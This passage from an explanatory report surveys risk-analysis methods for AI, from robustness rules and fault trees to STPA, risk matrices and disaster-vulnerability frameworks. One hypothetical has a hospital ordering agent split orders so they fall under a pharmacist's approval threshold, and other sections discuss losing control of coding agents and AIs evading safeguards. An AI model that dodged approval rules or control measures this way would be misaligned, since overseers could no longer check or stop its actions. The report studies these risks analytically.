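The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a different way to measure robustness, called info-gap theory. An analyst starts with a best guess about the future and a minimum acceptable result. She then asks how wrong the guess could be before an option might fall short:

robustness = the largest error *h* such that the option gives an acceptable result in every future within *h* of the best guess.

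The analyst chooses the option with the highest robustness. Suppose the developer's best guess is 18 months of warning and 12 months of building, and either figure could be wrong by up to *h* months. In the worst case, the warning is 18 − *h* months and the building time is 12 + *h*. Starting at the threshold is certain to work only if *h* is no more than 3. Starting six months earlier raises that limit to 6, and starting a year earlier raises it to 9. The analyst needs no probabilities to calculate how much error each option can tolerate.

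Critics, notably the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, object that this method searches only around the best guess. If uncertainty is severe, that guess may be badly wrong, and what happens near it may matter little. Suppose a government expects a dangerous model in January 2030 and can afford one of two response teams. A temporary team would be on duty from nine months before that date until nine months after it. A permanent team would start eight months before the date and never disband. The temporary team has a robustness of nine months and the permanent team only eight, so a government using this method would pick the temporary team, even though the permanent team would also cope with a model that arrived five years late.

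A defender could reply that small errors matter more because they are more likely, but then the method relies on a judgement of likelihood after all. Robust Decision Making avoids this problem by sampling the whole range of futures, though analysts must still decide how wide that range is.

### Is robustness a good rule for choosing?

Robust Decision Making is mainly a way of exploring a decision, but its developers also recommend a rule for making one. The rule, known as robust satisficing, is to choose the option that does acceptably well over the widest range of futures, or of probability distributions. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether this rule is defensible. They judge it by its reasoning because there is no useful track record, as the methods are too new and the policies take too long to show results.

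Robust strategies are attractive mainly because they guard against wrong probability estimates. The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers on climate change to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that such a policy could be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. They object similarly to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which uses only the most pessimistic distribution. If two policies do about equally badly at the extreme, the rule ignores that one does much better in moderately bad conditions.

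#### Hidden probabilities

An analyst who says that one option succeeds in more futures than another needs a way to count futures, and counting each one once has the same effect as treating them as equally likely. If the AI developer scores 1 when the safeguard is ready and 0 when it is late, the equal-weights rule ranks the three starting dates exactly as a count of successes does. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the operational researchers who proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972 had already seen this. Robust satisficing then has the same weakness as equal weights, which is that the choice can change when someone splits a future in two.

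An analyst could count probability distributions instead of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence of this. If the evidence is too poor to support any single distribution, then none of those in the set is the correct one, and the share that favours an option is not the probability that the option is right. But they aren't sure how persuasive the defence is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests there is a correct distribution. The defence doesn't work for counting futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

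#### Why settle for "acceptable"?

The economist Herbert Simon recommended accepting a good enough option when looking for a better one takes time and effort. That doesn't explain why someone should choose the worse of two options she already knows about. Taken literally, a rule that permits any acceptable policy would let a government choose a climate policy that cut emissions less and cost more than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest first identifying the acceptable options, then ruling out any that are worse than another in every future.

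They find a better argument in voting. Suppose each probability distribution is a voter, and 60% of them favour a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology, while 40% favour a tax alone. If each votes only for its favourite, the combined policy wins. But if someone proposes two versions of the combined policy, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. If voters can instead approve every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one combined policy will also approve the other, so the two versions no longer split the vote.

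This argument works only if the standard for "acceptable" stays the same when the list of options changes. In Robust Decision Making, analysts often define that standard by regret, the gap between an option and the best one available. Adding an option can then change which of the others count as acceptable, much as adding the emergency programme changed the regulator's choice under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, there would be no regret in this technical sense, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

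They do not endorse the rule. Letting voters approve several options may be better than making them pick one, but other voting methods, which need no standard of acceptability, may be better still.

#### A rival to expected value, or an approximation?

Some advocates of these methods see no conflict with expected value. They suppose an analyst with unlimited time would arrive at a good model and sensible probabilities, and then maximise expected value. Real analysts have only a crude model, and the strategy that scores best on it may do so because of the model's mistakes. Suppose ten strategies are each worth 100, and the model's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest estimate will be about 131 on average. Choosing a strategy that does acceptably well on many versions of the model makes the choice depend less on any one version's mistakes.

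Others reply that even unlimited time wouldn't produce a single set of probabilities, because the evidence may support several equally well. A robust strategy would then have no ideal answer to approximate, and robustness would have to be justified as a rule in its own right.

Both sides could run the same simulations today but would respond differently to a better model. Someone who sees robustness as an approximation should return to expected value once the model is good enough. Lempert and his colleagues also accept expected value when risks are well defined, so in practice the two sides may disagree only about how good the evidence has to be. The approximation view also needs testing, since a robust strategy can still be a poor choice. Researchers have tested some of the method's tools in laboratories, but there is little evidence on whether these tools lead to better decisions than a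 careful best guess.

### Proposals to model AI governance

Two proposals posted online, in 2023 and 2026, would apply these methods to AI governance. The first would simulate developers, governments, campaign groups and users, each following their own rules and reacting to one another. Analysts would vary both the uncertain quantities and policies such as transparency rules and funding for safety research. They would identify the futures with the worst results, search for combinations of policies that do well in them, and then test those combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. The author sketches two uses, one on fairness between demographic groups and one on existential risk, and calls both sketches very rough and preliminary.

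The 2026 proposal is to build an open-source model that research institutes could adapt to test their own plans, possibly with help from a new consultancy. One of its examples is a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. The best response could depend on whether the chip factories survived, whether the United States had stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. An institute that had worked through these combinations could have the right proposal and contacts ready. The author also warns that institutes using the same model might all make the same mistakes.

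Neither proposal came with a working model. Free software for this kind of analysis exists, but according to the 2026 proposal, it had no known users in AI governance.

Building the model for AI would be much harder than it was for the Colorado. Water that enters a reservoir must stay there, flow out, evaporate or seep away, and the rules for operating the dams are written down. The planners were mainly unsure about the inputs, such as future rainfall and demand. With AI, people also disagree about how the inputs lead to results, for example whether licensing would make developers more careful or drive them abroad. Analysts could include both possibilities, but if neither were right, all their thousands of runs would share the same error.

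Smaller models may be more useful for now. The warning-time example has only one relation, a comparison between two lengths of time, which anyone can check. A developer could replace the invented building times with records of how long its past safeguards took to build. Warning times would be harder to estimate, but the developer could start with how long others took to match earlier AI models.

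## Hazard analysis

A simulation can cover only the failures that someone has put into the model. Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries look for possible failures through hazard analysis, tracing how a system could cause harm. They can learn a lot this way before estimating any probabilities.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order its medicines. The agent reads the stock record, predicts how much the wards will need and sends orders to a supplier. An alarm sounds if the stock record shows that a medicine is running low, and a pharmacist checks the shelves once a week. The hospital wants to know how it could run out of an antibiotic.

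### Fault trees

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm and works backwards through its causes. She joins causes with AND if the harm requires all of them, and with OR if any one is enough. The antibiotic's tree might look like this:

- The hospital runs out if the supplier fails to deliver, OR if the agent doesn't order in time AND nobody notices.
- The agent doesn't order in time if it has stopped working OR the stock record is too high.
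- Nobody notices if the alarm stays silent AND the pharmacist misses the shortage.
- The alarm stays silent if it is broken OR the stock record is too high.

A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the harm. It is minimal if taking away any one of them would prevent the harm. This tree has three minimal cut sets:

1. The supplier fails to deliver.
2. The stock record is too high, and the pharmacist misses the shortage.
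3. The agent has stopped working, the alarm is broken, and the pharmacist misses the shortage.

The list shows that the supplier alone can cause a shortage. It also shows that the alarm is a poor backup for the agent, because a wrong stock record makes both fail. If the agent works well for a year and the hospital drops the weekly check to save time, a wrong stock record will be enough on its own to cause a shortage.

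Suppose that in a given month the agent has a 1% chance of stopping, the stock record has a 2% chance of being too high, and the alarm has a 5% chance of being broken. Suppose also that the pharmacist misses 10% of shortages. The chance that the ordering and both checks fail together is then about 0.2%. An analyst who overlooked that the agent and the alarm share the stock record would treat their failures as independent and get 0.02%, a tenth of the correct figure. If the hospital replaced the alarm with one that weighed the shelves, the chance would fall to about 0.015%.

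An event tree runs in the other direction, from an initial failure to its possible results. Starting from a wrong stock record, the analyst asks whether the pharmacist notices and, if she doesn't, whether a neighbouring hospital can lend some antibiotic. If the neighbour can't help in 20% of cases, the chance that patients go without because of a wrong record is 2% × 10% × 20%, or 0.04%. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree was a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors.

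### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Now suppose the pharmacist must approve any order above $5,000, and the agent finds that small orders arrive sooner. It starts splitting large orders into small ones, which nobody reviews. The agent, the approval rule and the pharmacist are all working as designed, but the hospital could end up with $50,000 of medicine that will expire before anyone can use it.

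Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems are of this kind. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes her view that they usually begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken component. Her method for finding them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has five steps:

1. List the *losses*, which are outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. The hospital's losses are patients going without treatment and money wasted on expired medicine.
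2. List the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. One is holding less antibiotic than the wards will need before the next delivery.
3. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information they get back. The pharmacist sets the agent's limits and can pause it, and the agent sends her a weekly summary of its orders.
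4. Look for *unsafe control actions* by asking how each instruction could cause a hazard.
5. Trace the *causes* of each unsafe control action.

In the fourth step, the analyst asks the same four questions about every instruction.

| How could it be unsafe? | The agent's order | The pharmacist's instruction to pause the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent doesn't order extra before an outbreak | She lets it keep over-ordering |
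| Given when harmful | It orders a drug that the wards are about to stop using | She pauses it during a shortage |
| Too early or too late | It orders after the supplier has closed for a holiday | She pauses it after the unwanted medicine has arrived |
| Ended too soon or too late | A standing order ends before the outbreak does | She forgets to restart it |

The pharmacist might pause the agent too late because she needs a manager's permission, or because the weekly summary arrives six days after the order. The hospital could let her pause the agent without permission and send her a daily summary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly notes that a loss can happen while every component in a control loop works properly.

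An analyst drawing a fault tree could include a late pause as a cause only if she thought of it. STPA makes it harder to miss because she has to consider the timing of every instruction. However, STPA doesn't show which hazards she finds are the most serious, and another analyst might draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

### An application to AI developers

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on public documents from real developers. They looked for ways people could lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

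The analysis does not use fault trees because people might lose control of AI gradually, without any part failing or any clear event that starts it. It also does not estimate probabilities, because there is no standard way to divide loss of control into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still too immature.

Their analysis begins with six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the company's safeguards no longer match what the model can do. The control structure consists of a safety team, the engineers, the agent and the company's code. In one unsafe control action, much like the pharmacist's late pause, the safety team stops the agent only after it has done damage, because either the company takes too long to decide or the warning arrives late. Tests of the model alone would not reveal these delays.

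Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. They used the first to review developers' published safety frameworks, and found that these listed someone who could expand a model's use but no one with matching power to restrict it. The companies may have such a person without mentioning it in the frameworks. They used the second to examine how ordinary work could weaken safeguards over time, such as when staff grant more and more exceptions or a new model replaces the one the safeguards were designed for.

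These findings are possibilities that a developer would need to check, since the documents describe how work is supposed to happen, not how it actually happens. The method for studying gradual change assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an AI that deliberately evades its safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the hazards because any ranking based on public information would look more precise than it was. A developer could rank them better using records of its own incidents.

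They used a language model to suggest possible causes, and they warn that this may have affected which ones they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to software that uses AI in this way. The hazards it identifies include a report going out with unresolved errors.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. These systems are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to step in. Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but simple, universities as complex but loosely coupled, and nuclear power stations as both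 complex and tightly coupled. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

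Perrow thought that an organisation could not meet the demands of both complexity and tight coupling. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when the parts of a complex system interact in surprising ways, but tight coupling makes events move so fast that everyone needs to follow a central plan without hesitation. More safety devices might not help, because each one adds complexity. He concluded that countries should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on Perrow to describe AI risks in which small failures combine in unforeseen ways, and recommends STPA for analysing them.

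Perrow's critics point to organisations that run complex, fast-moving operations with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied several of these "high-reliability organisations", such as American aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. They attributed the good records to constant training, plenty of backups and a culture in which people report their own mistakes. Authority also shifted in an emergency, and even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck could stop a landing. This suggests an organisation can follow a central plan most of the time and still let people on the spot take over when necessary.

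It is less clear that other organisations could copy them. Carrier crews practise the same operations thousands of times, whereas AI developers may replace their models every few months. Leveson and others have also argued that air traffic control isn't tightly coupled, because controllers keep aircraft far apart to give themselves time to fix mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the apparently excellent safety record of American nuclear weapons, found many near-accidents, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

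Critics also say that Perrow's theory can't be tested. He didn't predict how often accidents should happen, so a serious accident seems to confirm the theory, while its supporters can attribute decades of safety to luck. There is also no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. The high-reliability theory has a similar weakness if its supporters can decide after an accident that the organisation was never highly reliable. To test either theory fairly, researchers would have to rate many systems for complexity, coupling and working practices before looking at their accident records.

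In 2026, several developers' AI models reached external organisations during misconfigured tests. A routine check can catch a wrong setting, so these incidents are weak evidence that accidents are inevitable. The incidents fit Leveson's account better, because the developers' controls were inadequate for the systems they were testing.

### Risk matrices

A hospital or government that has found dozens of hazards has to decide which to deal with first. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes how Britain's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

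In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. To see why, suppose a hospital uses a two-by-two matrix in which a likelihood above 50% and a loss above $500,000 each count as high. It rates a risk "low" if neither is high, "medium" if one is, and "high" if both are.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
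|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded storeroom | 60% | $150,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| Failed computer upgrade | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |

The matrix ranks the flood above the upgrade, although the upgrade has a larger expected loss. Such errors can be systematic. Suppose that for each of the hospital's risks, the likelihood and the loss as a percentage of $1 million add up to 75, as they do for the flood (60 + 15) and the upgrade (40 + 35). Every "low" risk would then have an expected loss above $125,000, and every "medium" risk would have one below that. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would always be wrong, and would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

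The problem arises when frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large, which is common. A risk matrix works better when the more likely risks are also more severe. Filling in a matrix can also prompt a team to discuss its hazards, but the team could have that discussion without using the ratings to set priorities.

### Estimating the probabilities

Nuclear engineers avoid coarse ratings by combining fault and event trees with measured failure rates, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why this is hard for AI. A power grid consists of generators, transformers and other parts with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like these. A model may also fail in ways that nobody designed or expected.

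This version of hazard analysis starts with a broad search for hazards. Assessors list a model's abilities, its areas of knowledge, the tools and systems it can use, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each one at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from success as well as failure. For example, an AI agent that buys a hospital's supplies might be so good at finding discounts that every order goes to one supplier, or it might confuse milligrams with micrograms.

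The assessors then break each scenario into steps and multiply their probabilities, for example:

P(harm) = P(the model has the ability) × P(someone misuses it, if it does) × P(harm follows, if they do).

The assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the assessors record their evidence and assumptions.

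Wide bands are a reasonable way to express rough estimates, but the table is still a risk matrix. Suppose a severity band covers losses from $10 million to $100 million. An 11% chance of losing $11 million would rank at least as high as a 9% chance of losing $99 million, because it falls in a higher likelihood band and the same severity band. But its expected loss is $1.2 million, compared with $8.9 million for the other (own arithmetic).

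When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method uses the highest estimate, and the final report gives the highest risk level in each category. This makes it harder to overlook a serious danger. But figures chosen for caution will be too high for an ordinary expected-loss calculation, and a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same score as a system with fifty such scenarios. The method is a spreadsheet that was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

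SaferAI, the research organisation where most of Touzet's co-authors work, wants estimates in ordinary units such as dollars per year. Its researchers have modelled how AI might increase the damage from cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. The table gives an invented example.

| | Without AI | With AI |
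|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attacks per group each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $8 million | $28.8 million |

No single quantity rises by more than 60%, but expected damage rises by 260%. The researchers take the figures without AI from historical data, then ask experts how a model's score on a test of hacking ability would change each quantity. They have also tried using language models in place of some experts. Because the answers are uncertain, a computer draws thousands of possible values for each quantity and calculates the damage each time, which gives a range of estimates. Jackson and colleagues report that AI increased the risk in their risk models across different types of attack, but for different reasons. In some cases attackers gained new abilities, while in others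 they could attack more often or needed less skill.

Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which can badly distort the results. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts think that AI's chance of success at each step is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If the steps are independent, the average chance of completing all five is 0.24%. But an AI that is good at one step will probably be good at the others. If the five chances are either all 10% or all 50%, the average is 1.6%, more than six times as large (own arithmetic). Including these correlations is difficult because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five inputs to 45 for ten.

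Jackson and colleagues have proposed Bayesian networks as an alternative. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which the analyst specifies how the probability of each event depends on its causes. In the hospital's network, arrows would run from the stock record to both the agent and the alarm, so the analyst couldn't overlook that both depend on it. New evidence about one event updates the probabilities of related events. For example, suppose a spot check finds a discrepancy 90% of the time when the record is wrong and 5% when it is right. A discrepancy would raise the chance that the record is wrong from 2% to 27%, and the chance that the agent won't order in time from 3% to 28%.

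Jackson and colleagues want to use Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a level that should trigger an audit or a pause in releasing a model. But the networks need many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't represent loops, such as defenders adapting to attackers who then adapt to the defenders.

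### Whether the numbers help

Touzet and colleagues argue that decision-makers can't compare measures using scenarios that lack estimates. Chin, for example, draws pathways from hazard to harm for six catastrophic AI risks without giving probabilities. The pathways show where someone could intervene, but not which intervention would help most.

The hospital has the same problem if it can afford a second supplier or an alarm that weighs the shelves, but not both. If the supplier fails to deliver in only 0.1% of months, a second supplier would lower the monthly chance of a shortage by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the new alarm would lower it by about 0.19. If the two cost the same, the hospital should buy the alarm, even though the supplier looks more urgent on the fault tree because it can cause a shortage alone.

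This advice depends on the estimate that the pharmacist misses 10% of shortages. If she misses only 2%, the second supplier is the better choice, and the break-even point is about 5%. The hospital can estimate her actual miss rate by occasionally removing a few boxes from the shelves and recording how often she notices.

Nobody can run a test like that on a complete pathway to an AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk modelling and identified validation as among the least developed areas. There are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, and waiting for some would defeat the model's purpose. Even for cyberattacks, reports of the damage vary widely, and few include how much AI contributed. Estimating what attackers could have done without AI will also become harder as more of them use it.

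Workshop participants worried that detailed models would make this problem worse. Each added step needs another estimate, and without good data the result may look precise while depending heavily on guesses. Carlucci and colleagues had the same concern when they declined to rank their hazards. The participants also disagreed about whether language models could stand in for experts. A language model resembles the AI systems whose risks it would estimate, so it may share their blind spots.

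Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. For example, a randomised trial can compare novices who attempt a task with an AI model's help to novices who attempt it without. The difference can then replace an expert's guess about how much AI helps at that step. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the result, and record the evidence behind every assumption. Most participants thought analysts should update a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not just on fixed dates.

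These checks can't show whether a model leaves out an important pathway. Participants noted that many current models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their totals are better read as lower bounds. Such a model can help a government compare two safeguards, but a low total doesn't show that an AI system is safe.

Comparisons may also remain correct despite errors that would make a total useless. If the hospital's stock record is wrong in 4% of months instead of 2%, the chance of a shortage rises from about 0.3% to 0.5%, but the new alarm is still the better purchase. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several models with different assumptions and looking for measures that rank well in all of them. As with the robust strategies described earlier, this helps little if all the models share the same mistake.

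Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. The hospital could make such a guarantee by giving its agent no access to orders for controlled drugs. For many of the worst AI risks, developers can't yet offer a comparable guarantee, because they train their models instead of specifying how the models work, and can't fully predict what the models will do. Touzet and colleagues recommend research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe.

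## Vulnerability, exposure and resilience

Developers can't yet prove that most AI systems are safe, so hospitals, power companies and governments have to expect that some failures and attacks will reach them. The harm depends partly on what is hit. An earthquake that would harm nobody in an empty desert can kill thousands of people in a town of badly built houses. For this reason, disaster researchers often say that there is "no such thing as a natural disaster".

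### Five factors

An essay by Nathaniel Cooke describes five factors that appear in most models of disaster risk. For each factor, the table gives one measure for a village in an earthquake zone and one for a hospital network facing criminals who use AI to break into computers.

| Factor | Meaning | Earthquake | AI-enabled cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could do the damage | Stop pumping waste water into a nearby fault | AI developers block requests for attack code |
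| Exposure | The people and things in its path | Build new houses away from the fault | Take scanners offline if they don't need the internet |
| Vulnerability | How easily they come to harm | Reinforce weak walls | Separate the hospitals' systems, so that one stolen password can't open them all |
| Adaptive capacity | Skills and resources for coping | Train villagers in first aid | Practise working from paper records |
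| Response | What people do just before, during or after the event | Send rescue teams | Divert ambulances and restore data from backups |

The hospitals have little control over the hazard, but they can work on the other four factors without knowing how likely an attack is. These measures are useful no matter who the attacker is, like the steps that players agreed on in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

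A response can also make things worse. In one of Cooke's examples, a bystander tries to cut the bullet out of someone who has been shot. Hospital staff could make a similar mistake by shutting down the whole network to stop an intruder, which might also cut off the monitors in intensive care.

### A checklist, not an equation

Writers on disasters sometimes present the factors as a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Capacity × Response.

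Cooke warns against putting numbers into the formula. Its factors overlap. For example, a nurse who can work from paper records makes her ward less vulnerable and adds to its capacity, so an analyst could easily count her twice. Read literally, the formula also implies that a better response increases the risk.

The factors have no natural units, so an analyst would have to invent scores. Suppose she rates exposure and vulnerability from 1 to 5. Hospital A scores 1 and 5, and hospital B scores 2 and 2. Multiplying gives A a 5 and B a 4, so A seems to be at greater risk. On a scale from 0 to 4, the products would be 0 × 4 = 0 for A and 1 × 1 = 1 for B, so B would seem to be at greater risk (own arithmetic).

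Multiplication correctly implies that a hazard can't harm anyone who is completely out of its reach. Otherwise, the formula works best as a list of questions. For example, an analyst who has written three pages about hackers and nothing about backups can use it to see what she has left out.

The Pressure and Release model asks how people became vulnerable and traces the causes back through three stages. *Unsafe conditions* are the weaknesses present when the hazard strikes, such as old hospital computers that share one password. *Dynamic pressures* produce those conditions, for example a rush to put records online when the hospitals have few security staff. *Root causes* lie further back, in how a society distributes money and power, and might include a funding system that rewards treating patients but not maintaining computers. The model was developed for natural hazards, in response to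 earlier work that had concentrated on the physics of floods and earthquakes and neglected why poor people suffered most. Tracing causes this far back reveals more places to act, but a root cause may take decades to change, and its link to any particular disaster is harder to prove.

### Whether researchers neglect vulnerability

Cooke and Sempere think that people who study global catastrophes have learned too little from this work. They mainly criticize effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and the forecasters close to it. In their view, these groups tend to picture a catastrophe as a random event in which a single hazard strikes all of humanity.

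Cooke gives a counterexample in which climate change, inequality and AI-generated misinformation drive a group of terrorists to engineer several viruses and release them at airports. Everyone dies, largely because dysfunctional governments fail to respond in time. A forecaster who sorts extinctions by cause would probably classify this one as synthetic biology, which leaves out most of the points at which somebody could have prevented it.

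In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar criticism of the methods used to study existential risk. They wanted the field to examine vulnerability, exposure and response as well as hazards.

Cooke admits that it is hard to cite evidence for a lack of work on vulnerability. He relies on a survey of well-known books, unpublished when he wrote, and on the lists of interests at effective altruism conferences, which name only hazards. But researchers in the field have studied underground refuges and ways to grow food after a volcanic eruption darkens the sky, neither of which prevents the hazard. His criticism is fairer as a complaint about emphasis than as a claim that nobody has studied vulnerability.

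The emphasis may also be partly justified for AI. People can't prevent earthquakes, but they do decide whether to build and release an AI model. If one developer can remove a dangerous ability before release, doing so may cost far less than protecting every hospital from it.

### Existential vulnerabilities

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018), the legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas make the fullest attempt to apply the disaster researchers' view to human extinction. They describe a hazard as what kills us and a vulnerability as how we die, and they sort vulnerabilities by how they arise.

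| Type | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human, on Earth, now | Everyone needs a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | There is no warning system for supervolcanoes |
| Active | Something people built or do | Much of the world depends on a few staple crops, which one disease could destroy |
| Intended | Someone keeps it on purpose | An intelligence agency hides a software flaw so that it can use it against rivals |

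The last three types correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, and each calls for a different remedy. If the hospitals have no backups, someone has to pay for them. If they all run the same flawed software, its maker has to repair it. But if a government agency knows about the flaw and is keeping it secret so it can use it for spying, more money for repairs may not help, and officials have to decide whether that spying matters more than the hospitals' safety.

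Liu and colleagues argue that with enough vulnerability, a modest shock could start a chain of failures that ends in disaster. They think research on AI has focused too much on superintelligence and too little on such chains. For example, AI surveillance that might catch someone engineering a virus could also help a dictator find his opponents, or reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons and so tempt a rival to strike first. Lesser harms such as unemployment and propaganda could make people distrust governments, which would then find it harder to cooperate against any threat.

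According to *What could go wrong?*, the United Nations' disaster office looked in a 2023 report for hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe when combined with certain vulnerabilities.

These arguments show that such chains are possible, but not how likely they are. Liu and colleagues support their argument with research on past civilisations, some of which seem to have collapsed after small shocks. Those collapses were regional, though, and people elsewhere survived them. Liu and colleagues reply that the world's societies have now merged into one system, so the next collapse might not stay local. But trade and shared science also let one region help another.

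Their list is also very broad and unranked. It includes ageing, greeting customs that spread disease and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. They warn that repairing one vulnerability may create another. For instance, if every hospital moved its backups to the same secure provider, an attack on that provider could affect them all.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Three Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), classify defences by the stage at which they stop a catastrophe. Prevention keeps it from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience, which they define more narrowly than most writers do, keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. To cause extinction, a threat has to get past all three layers, so its probability is

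*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

If these are 10%, 20% and 5% for an engineered virus, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, but a cut of one percentage point reduces it more in layers with lower probabilities. Lowering *c* from 10% to 9% reduces the total to 0.09%, while lowering *e* from 5% to 4% reduces it to 0.08% (own arithmetic). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which layer's probability society can halve the most times with a given budget.

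This usually favours spending on all three layers, because further improvements to any one layer become more expensive. Suppose the first halving in each layer costs $1 billion, and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before. Spending $3 billion on prevention alone would halve *c* twice, cutting the chance of extinction to a quarter of its original value. Spending $1 billion on each layer would cut it to an eighth (own arithmetic).

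The rule has exceptions, such as large asteroids. Almost nothing could keep the damage local after an impact, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would leave out the response layer and spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

One event can also weaken several layers at once. A regional war might not threaten humanity by itself, but it could stop governments from cooperating against a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example from aviation, whose deadliest accident was a collision between two airliners on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to this one that crews could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Some of these links are easy to remove. For example, a hospital can keep a paper copy of its plan for a power cut.

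### Resilience as AI policy

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they set out what governments should do instead. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Others expect superintelligent AI within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government can't just compromise between these views, because a measure that suits one may do harm if the other is correct.

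Their main example is nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful models to a few closely supervised companies. If superintelligence is near, fewer developers might mean fewer chances to lose control of it. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy reduces competition and leaves thousands of products dependent on a handful of models, so a single flaw could affect them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help in both cases, such as stronger cyberdefences, reporting of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email provider can check who sent the message and where its links lead.

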